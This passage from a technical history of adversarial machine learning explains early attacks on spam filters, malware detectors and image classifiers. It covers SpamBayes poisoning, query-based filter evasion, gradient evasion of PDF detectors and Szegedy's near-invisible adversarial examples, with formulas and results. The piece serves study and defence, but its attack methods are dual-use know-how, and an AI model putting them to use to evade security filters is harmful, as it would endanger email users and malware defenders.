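# Data poisoning, adversarial patches and gradient-based attacks: the first attacks on image classifiers and the research field they started

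## How an image classifier learns, and where an attacker can interfere

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as cat, truck or stop sign. Engineers collect pictures, label each one correctly, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers found several ways to deliberately make these programs fail. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the pictures or labels used for training. In a gradient-based attack on a finished classifier, the attacker uses calculus to find the small changes to a picture's pixels that will most increase the classifier's error. An adversarial patch is a printed sticker that makes the classifier report a category the attacker has chosen whenever the sticker is in view. These categories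 of attack overlap, because attackers also use gradients to design patches and some kinds of poisoned training data.

Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks and the defences against them, began with spam filters rather than images. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024. The attacks on images all exploit how a classifier turns pixels into an answer, or how training sets the numbers inside it.

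### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores a picture as a grid of brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The values, written in a single row, form a vector, $x$. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high becomes a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers often divide the values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

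A classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns one score per class. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Each class has its own weights. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from a Stanford University course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a picture with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a bias of 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog weights give 437.9, the highest score of the three classes, so the classifier labels the picture "dog".

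Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is, and that number is the loss. Most image classifiers first turn the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The loss is then $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In another example from the lecture, scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. If the correct class is the one that scored 3.2, the loss is −log 0.13 = 2.04. The loss would be about 2.3 if the probability were spread evenly over ten classes, and 0 if the correct class had a probability of 1.

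### Two gradients of the same loss

Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the training pictures small. The tool for the search is the gradient with respect to the weights, a list with one slope per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight alone rises. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization and Optimization*, find one such slope by brute force: they raise a weight from 0.34 to 0.3401, the loss falls from 1.25347 to 1.25322, and the slope is therefore −2.5. Doing this for millions of weights would take far too long. Backpropagation, a procedure that applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss, gives all the slopes in one pass. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step against its slope:

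$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The algorithm repeats the step many times, usually averaging the gradient over a small batch of pictures (32, 64 and 128 are common sizes).

But the loss depends on the picture as well as on the weights. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes as each pixel changes. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which has one slope per pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation also computes this gradient efficiently. The attacker uses it to change the pixels so that the loss rises, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss.

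A classifier for two-pixel pictures can show both. Suppose the picture is $x = (0.7, 0.3)$, the classes are cat and dog, and the right answer is cat. Let $s$ be the cat score minus the dog score, with weights $w = (2, -3)$ and no bias. Then $s = 1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5$. Since this is positive, the classifier correctly answers "cat", with probability 0.62. With two classes, the softmax loss for a cat picture simplifies to $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, which is 0.47 here, and its slope with respect to $s$ is −0.378. Since $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the slope for each weight is −0.378 times the pixel it multiplies, and the slope for each pixel is −0.378 times its weight.

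Training uses the weight gradient, (−0.26, −0.11). One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to (2.26, −2.89). The same picture now gets $s$ = 0.72, and the loss drops from 0.47 to 0.40.

The attacker leaves the weights at (2, −3) and uses the input gradient, (−0.76, 1.13). Its signs mean that darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both raise the loss. Shifting each pixel by 0.15 in those directions gives (0.55, 0.45), and $s$ becomes 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. The loss rises to 0.83 and the answer changes to "dog". Brightening both pixels by 0.15 instead leaves $s$ at 0.35, so the answer is still "cat". Of the four ways to move each pixel up or down by 0.15, only the one that follows the input gradient changes the answer. A shift of 0.15 would be easy to see, but a real picture has hundreds or thousands of values to adjust instead of two, so much smaller shifts can be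 enough.

### Two kinds of classifier and three datasets

The support vector machine, or SVM, was a standard classifier before deep learning, and it was the first target of gradient-based poisoning. In its basic form it separates two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, by a boundary with as wide a gap as possible on either side. The gap is the margin. Real data seldom separate cleanly, so training trades the width of the margin against the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,g(x))$, where $g(x)$ is the score. A training point beyond the margin on its correct side costs nothing. The two-pixel cat, with its score of 0.5, would cost 0.5 even though the answer is right, because it lies inside the margin. The boundary depends only on the training points on the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. These are the support vectors. To get a curved boundary, engineers replace the plain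 weighted sum of pixels with a kernel $k(x, x_i)$, a measure of similarity between the input and a training point, so that the score becomes

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b$$

with learned weights $\alpha_i$ that are zero except at the support vectors. Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, a keynote lecture by one of the first researchers to attack SVMs with gradients, derives the input gradient of this formula. A curved boundary therefore does not hide the direction of attack.

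Most of the later attacks are on convolutional networks. A linear classifier treats a picture as one long row of numbers and ignores which pixels are neighbours, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters over the picture. In an example from *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a 5 × 5 pixel filter passes over a 32 × 32 picture and produces a 28 × 28 map, in which each number is a weighted sum of one small region. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero. Further layers apply filters to the maps, pooling layers shrink them, and the last layers combine everything into class scores. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Gradient descent trains all the layers together, and the same chain of derivatives runs back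 to the pixels. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, but transformers, a design from language processing, have since replaced them in much of the field.

The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet used for most attacks contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

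### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is the change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to a picture. If the classifier gets the changed picture $x + \delta$ wrong, that picture is an adversarial example. Researchers usually cap the size of $\delta$, and they measure size in several ways. Take a picture of four pixels and the perturbation $\delta$ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0):

- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
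- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.4.

Some papers also use L0, the number of changed pixels, which is 2 here. On real pictures, the measures can give very different sizes for the same change. A shift of 0.1 in all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an L-infinity size of 0.1, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L1 size of 78.4. Limits given in different measures are therefore not comparable, and they lead to different sorts of attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), an earlier survey with the same title as Biggio's lecture, reports that an L2 or L-infinity limit usually leads to slight changes across the whole picture. An L1 limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like scattered grains of salt and pepper.

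None of these numbers is a good measure of what a person notices. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used L0, L2 and L-infinity in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but acknowledged that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. The Stanford lecture on linear classifiers shows three altered copies of a portrait: one with parts blocked out, one moved by one pixel, and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, but a person would hardly notice the one-pixel move and would easily see the blocked-out parts.

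### Threat models

An attacker can interfere with the training data or with the test input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data, and ordinary gradient descent then produces weights that fail in the way the attacker planned. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the input, looking for the $\delta$ that makes $L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ as large as possible within the size limit. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate poison changes $\theta$, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the classifier to find out what the poison does. A backdoor attack requires access to both training data and test input, because the attacker plants a response to a chosen mark, the trigger, during training and later puts the trigger into an input. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require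 control of both training and test data.

How much any of this matters depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model specifies these three things, and without one, a report that an attack or defence works means little.

An attacker may want to get particular inputs past a system that otherwise works normally, which security researchers call an integrity violation. The attacker may also want to make the system useless to everyone, which is an availability violation, or to extract private information. An evasion attack on an image classifier is called targeted if it has to produce one chosen wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Biggio and Roli, following older security work, instead use "targeted" for attacks on a specific set of inputs or users, whatever the wrong answer may be. Writers on poisoning often use the word this way too.

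An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute input gradients, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to learn how badly a system can fail. An attacker without it can train a surrogate model, compute gradients on that, and hope that the attack transfers to the real target. Biggio and Roli object to describing black-box attackers as ignorant. Someone attacking a classifier of animal images, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what its training pictures looked like.

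Capability covers what the attacker can change and how much. It includes the size limit on a perturbation, the share of the training set the attacker controls, and whether the attacker can also change the labels. Some limits don't concern size. With a sticker, for example, the attacker can change one region of the picture freely but nothing outside it. In these terms, the attack on the two-pixel cat was a white-box evasion attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.15. Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two classes, as there were here.

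The main demonstrations from 2004 to 2018 follow, by year of first release. Conference publication often came later, so some histories date the same work a year later.

| Year | Researchers | Demonstration | Point of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues | Evasion of a spam filter | Test input |
| 2005 | Lowd and Meek | Evasion of spam filters through queries | Test input |
| 2006 | Newsome and colleagues | Poisoning of a worm-signature generator | Training data |
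| 2008 | Nelson and colleagues | Poisoning of a spam filter | Training data |
| 2012 | Biggio and colleagues | Gradient-based poisoning of an SVM | Training data |
| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues | Gradient-based evasion of SVMs and neural networks | Test input |
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Adversarial examples for deep networks | Test input |
| 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Fast gradient sign method | Test input |
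| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues | Black-box attack through a surrogate model | Test input |
| 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues | Printed adversarial examples | Test input |
| 2016 | Carlini and Wagner | Attacks that defeat defensive distillation | Test input |
| 2016 | Sharif and colleagues | Eyeglass frames against face recognition | Test input |
| 2016 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Universal perturbations | Test input |
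| 2017 | Athalye and colleagues | Solid adversarial objects | Test input |
| 2017 | Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers on road signs | Test input |
| 2017 | Gu and colleagues | Backdoors in neural networks | Both |
| 2017 | Brown and colleagues | Adversarial patch | Test input |
| 2018 | Shafahi and colleagues | Clean-label poisoning of neural networks | Training data |

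## Attacks on spam filters before attacks on images, 2004 to 2010

Spam gave people a financial reason to fool a classifier years before anyone attacked image classifiers. Many filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, which spam researchers call ham. For a message with words $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the filter computes

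$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{ham}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{ham})}$$

and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. This is a linear classifier, with words in place of pixels. Each word moves the total by a fixed amount, whatever else the message contains. A spammer who knows which words push the total down can therefore keep adding them until the message passes. The hard part is finding those words.

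### Evasion by adding words

Paul Graham, the programmer who popularised Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find the most innocent words in someone's email, because these are the names of friends and the vocabulary of a job, which differ for every recipient. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a filter called POPFile, presented a test of this claim at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that when random words were added to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

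His second attack used feedback from a web bug, a remote image in each message that notifies the sender when the recipient's email program loads it. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words, and trained a second, "evil" filter on the copies that got through. This produced a short list of words that could get spam past the first filter, apparently including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". One participant in a mailing-list discussion, *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott for a conference in Berkshire. So Graham was right that the words are personal, but a spammer with feedback could still discover them. Few spammers would send 10,000 messages to get past one recipient's filter, and an email program that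 blocks remote images cuts off the feedback. Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical.

The same year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering mathematically as a game. The spammer earns a fixed sum if a message gets through, minus a penalty for every change made to it. The filter's owner loses a little for each missed spam and much more for each lost legitimate email. The spammer's best move is the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the message's spam score below the filter's threshold. If every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer can find this set by adding words in order of how strongly they indicate legitimate email. For each incoming message, the filter can then estimate which spam messages an optimal spammer would have turned into this one, and include their probabilities when calculating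 how likely the message is to be spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They weighted a blocked legitimate email ten times as heavily as a missed spam message. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages at first, and all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. Against the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 and naive Bayes missed 408.

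The recovery depends on the spammer knowing the filter's whole model, and on the filter's owner knowing the spammer's costs and assuming optimal play. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *The security of machine learning* that the adversary-aware filter would misclassify some unaltered messages that the ordinary filter got right. Repeated play did not settle down either. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they soon looked innocent again.

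In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. The attack starts with the spam message the attacker would ideally send, which the filter blocks, and any message the filter accepts. It treats the accepted message as the ideal one with many words added or removed. The attacker tries to undo these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal that the filter still accepts, and then tries to replace pairs of changes with a single different one. When neither step helps any more, the message has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to get past the filter. Lowd and Meek proved this for linear filters whose features are the presence or absence of words, with every change counted equally. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the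 filter. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack needed 23 word changes and about 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. A list of the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 respectively, but required a few more changes. These medians exclude the runs in which the attack failed to start, 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. The query counts are high partly because they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries.

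### Misleading a learner with correctly labelled data

In all these attacks, the spammer alters messages but does not interfere with the filter's training. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes attacks on training in a different security application, blocking computer worms. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, and network operators block it with a signature, a set of byte patterns found in its traffic. The same three researchers had earlier built Polygraph, which generates signatures automatically. One of its methods collects samples of a worm and builds the signature from every pattern they all share.

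A worm's author can exploit this by adding useless patterns, called red herrings, to every copy. The signature then requires all of them, so the author can evade it by leaving one out. Once Polygraph catches a copy without that pattern, it corrects the signature, and the author leaves out another. Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm with 400 red herrings, one million vulnerable computers and 1,000 monitored addresses. The worm infected 330,000 of the computers, or 33%, whereas Polygraph stopped a worm without red herrings after 4,990 infections, or about 0.5%. The simulation favoured the defender by assuming that every new signature reached all computers instantly.

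Every sample in this attack is a real worm with the right label, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack. Newsome and colleagues also designed an attack on Polygraph's naive Bayes method, in which the worm carries patterns that occur together in a small share of innocent traffic. The system must then either block that traffic or let the worm through.

### Three axes for sorting attacks

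By 2006 there were enough attacks to need a classification. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one with three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack works through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone.
- **Security violation.** The attack violates either integrity, by getting something harmful past the system, or availability, by making the system unusable.
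- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set. An indiscriminate attack can succeed on any of a broad class. This axis is a continuous scale.

Causative attacks are what researchers now usually call poisoning, and exploratory integrity attacks are evasion. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues has an example from email for each combination of the first two axes:

| | Integrity | Availability |
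|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages built from the words of a planned spam, so that the filter later accepts the spam | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter later blocks ordinary email |
| Exploratory | Disguise a spam message with synonyms or added words | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

In the first case, a spammer could reorder the words of the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" to read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart. The attacks studied by Graham-Cumming, Dalvi and Lowd are all exploratory integrity attacks, while the red herrings are a causative integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning systems, and suspected that anyone who wants to disrupt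 a service without touching its training has easier ways to do it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation and still called the field "emerging".

### Poisoning SpamBayes

The Berkeley group then carried out a causative availability attack on a working filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues targeted SpamBayes, an open-source program with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that its users regularly retrain it on the email they receive. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers. The attack depends on every attack email entering training with the label "spam", which is accurate.

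SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, mostly words, and gives each token $w$ a raw spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the token. Suppose the training set has 5,000 of each, and the word "agenda" occurs in 100 ham emails and 1 spam. Its score is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is strong evidence of ham. Now the attacker sends 101 spam emails that all contain "agenda". $N_S$ becomes 5,101, $N_S(w)$ becomes 102, and the score rises to

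$$\frac{102/5{,}101}{102/5{,}101 + 100/5{,}000} \approx 0.50$$

The filter then averages the raw score with a default value, which counts for less the more training emails contain the token. To judge a message, it combines the scores of up to 150 tokens into one number between 0 and 1. A message that scores up to 0.15 is classified as ham, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything between as "unsure". Tokens that score between 0.4 and 0.6 don't count, so "agenda" no longer protects the emails that contain it. The scores of rarer words change more. A word that occurred in 10 ham emails and no spam would go from a raw score of 0 to 0.91, and would now count against the message. Huang and colleagues noted that although rare words are the easiest to poison, they are also less likely to appear in future email.

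Adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any word outside that email, except slightly through the total number of spam emails, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. More words therefore make the attack stronger, so an attacker who knows only the victim's language should send the whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call this the dictionary attack, and tried it with a 98,568-word English dictionary and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an online discussion network whose posts contain slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks.

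The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1%, made the filter useless by the researchers' standard, since most users would gain nothing from keeping it on. With the Usenet version of the attack, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. But the attack emails made up much more than 1% of the text. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set in the Usenet version, and 7 times as many in the dictionary version. At that rate, 101 would contain more than three times as many. A check on message length might have caught these emails, but the researchers deliberately did not consider such countermeasures.

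The focused attack aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain, such as the competitor's name and products, and sends spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 target emails, using 300 attack emails against a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's tokens, the attack changed the filter's classification of 12 of the 20 targets. With 100 attack emails and half the tokens guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial knowledge is enough because the spam scores of the guessed words rise far more than those of the other words fall.

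### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter trains on a new email, RONI trains two small filters, one with the email and one without it, and tests both on a set of emails with known labels. RONI discards the email if including it causes substantially more errors. In the first trial, adding a dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of 50 test messages. Adding ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught every attack email with no false alarms.

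In 2010, Barreno and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale and measured RONI's side effects. RONI again caught all the dictionary emails, but when there was no attack it also threw out 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of spam. The filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on ham but rose from 80% to 87% on spam, perhaps because some genuine spam confuses the filter more than it helps. Training with RONI took about a hundred times as long. RONI also risked rejecting new kinds of spam that users had labelled correctly, which would slow the filter's adaptation.

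RONI did little against the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every token of the target email, RONI removed only 25% of the attack emails, and the filter still misclassified about four targets in five. RONI measures how a training email affects the filter's accuracy on a test set. A focused attack targets one future email that may resemble nothing in that set, and a defender who doesn't know the target has no obvious way to test for the damage.

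### The hope that nonlinear classifiers would resist

The evasion attacks of Dalvi, Lowd and their colleagues all exploited linear filters, in which a good word helps by the same amount in every message. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input, so a list of good words might not be enough. Around 2013, some researchers still thought that nonlinear classifiers could resist evasion. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov provided evidence for this view that year, when they tested a detector that identified malicious PDF files by their structure. Their attack evaded a linear version of the detector, but a version using a nonlinear support vector machine was much harder to evade. Their attack did not follow the nonlinear model's own gradient, though, and within the year an attack that did showed that nonlinear classifiers could be evaded too.

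## The first gradient attacks on finished classifiers

Šrndić and Laskov's attack succeeded about half the time against the linear PDF detector, but with only 0.025% of malicious files against the nonlinear one. They suspected that a complex nonlinear transformation hid the features that mattered, and that an attacker would struggle to invert it. Biggio and Roli recall that this explanation led their group at the University of Cagliari to a simpler idea. An attacker can use the gradient of the classifier's score to find which features to change and in which direction, without inverting the transformation.

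### Descending the classifier's score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this idea into an optimisation problem. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. The classifier gives each input $x$ a score $g(x)$, which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x_0$ and solves

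$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures how much the input has changed and $d_{\max}$ is the most the attacker can afford. A score just below zero would already evade the classifier, but the defender could catch such an input by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore pushes the score as low as the limit allows.

The algorithm repeats a few steps:

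1. Compute the gradient of $g$ at the current input and rescale it to length 1.
2. Move the input a fixed distance against the gradient.
3. If the input is now more than $d_{\max}$ from $x_0$, move it back to the edge of the permitted region. This is called projection.
4. Stop when the score no longer falls noticeably.

For a linear classifier the gradient is just the list of weights, which is the same everywhere. For a nonlinear SVM it depends on the input. A common kernel is the radial basis function, or RBF, $k(x, x_i) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}$, which is close to 1 when the input is near the training point $x_i$ and falls towards 0 with distance. The gradient of the score is then

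$$\nabla g(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x, x_i)\,(x - x_i)$$

A step against this gradient moves the input away from nearby malicious support vectors and towards nearby legitimate ones.

Descent can also go wrong. Training shapes the score only where there are training data, so the attack may wander into an empty region and get stuck there with a score that is still positive. If the attacker is working from an estimate of the score, the estimate is also least reliable in such regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate inputs:

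$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum over $n$ legitimate samples is large where those samples are dense. $h$ sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term, which they called the mimicry term. It makes the descent less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

They first demonstrated the attack on MNIST digits. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a correctly classified 3 in steps of 10 grey levels. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels over the 784 pixels, which is an L1 size of 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale and about 2.5% of the largest change possible. Without the mimicry term, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it hardly looked like one. With $\lambda = 10$, the score fell more slowly, and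 the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. *AdversariaLib* (Corona, Biggio and Maiorca, 2016), which describes the group's open-source attack code, used the same example to point out that an attack image need not resemble its target class.

### Malicious PDF files

The main experiment was on malware. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) explains that researchers chose PDF files because these were the most dangerous kind of infected document from 2010 to 2014 and are easy to alter. A program can update a PDF by appending new objects and leaving the old ones in place, so an attacker can add harmless material without disturbing the malicious code. Removing material is riskier because it can corrupt the file.

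The detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked counted about 100 keywords, which mark the kinds of object in a file. The attack could only raise these counts, and $d_{\max}$ was the number of keywords added, up to 50. The researchers randomly split 500 malicious and 500 harmless files into equal training and test sets, and averaged their results over five such splits. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious ones it missed. The threshold was only rough, because each test set had roughly 250 harmless files and 0.5% of that is about one file.

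Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. The linear SVM's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "Linearized", until that keyword's count reached its cap. SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade, but the attack worked on them too.

The attack also worked when the attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, but had neither its weights nor its training data. The attacker collected 100 other files, labelled them with the detector, and trained a surrogate model on those labels. Gradient descent on the surrogate's score evaded the real detector only slightly less often than gradient descent on the detector's own score. The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because the 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data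 and the surrogate was the same type of classifier.

Neural networks appeared much more robust than SVMs because of a weakness in the attack. The networks in this test put their final score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the slope for every input feature then contains the factor $g(1-g)$, where $g$ is the sigmoid's output. This factor is 0.25 when $g$ is 0.5, but only 0.001 when $g$ is 0.999, so the score is almost flat around a file classified as malicious with high confidence. The algorithm's steps have a fixed length regardless of the slope, but each step there improves the score so little that the algorithm stops after a few. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow in these flat regions and made the networks considerably easier to evade. The same problem, known as vanishing gradients, later made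 several defences look stronger than they were.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

The other discovery came from researchers who were trying to understand neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked how little an image has to change before a network gives a different answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although Biggio and Roli report that the team had expected substantial ones, for instance to the background or the object's shape.

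For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class $l$ chosen in advance, they wanted to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation, $f$ is the network's answer and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The condition that the answer be exactly $l$ is hard to handle, since an answer is either right or wrong and has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for class $l$, which does have one:

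$$\text{minimise } c\,\lvert r \rvert + \text{loss}_f(x + r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second moves the image towards class $l$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. They solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the function's curvature and keeps every pixel within its permitted range.

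They then repeated this for different values of $c$, which is called a line search. They describe it as a search for the smallest $c$ that gives class $l$. But in the formula as printed, a larger $c$ penalises the perturbation more heavily, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest $c$ that still gives class $l$. The loss of a neural network is not convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so the method finds only an approximate minimum, and a smaller perturbation may exist. With a convex loss, it would find the true minimum.

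One target was AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Szegedy and colleagues altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Distortion here is the L2 size of the change divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. Over 64 examples it averaged 0.0065, or less than 2 of the 255 brightness levels. They report finding a nearly indistinguishable adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

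Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes, even when it was much larger, so the direction of a change mattered much more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial examples with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the network they were built for to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

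The MNIST results also gave an early hint that deep networks were not unusually easy to fool. Fooling plain linear classifiers took an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. This similarity fits the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a year later. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the figure for a linear classifier to 0.14, but that classifier misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits.

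Szegedy and colleagues suggested, without claiming to know the cause, that adversarial examples might lie in tiny "pockets" so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet so numerous that there is one near almost every image. They compared this to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a small change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This leaves room for great instability but does not show that it occurs.

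### How unevenly adversarial examples transferred

Szegedy and colleagues reported that a "relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, an effect called transfer. They first tested this on six MNIST models: three linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, two networks with two hidden layers each (100 units per layer in one, 200 in the other), and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. They altered the training images so that one model misclassified all of them, then tested the other models on the same images. The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified.

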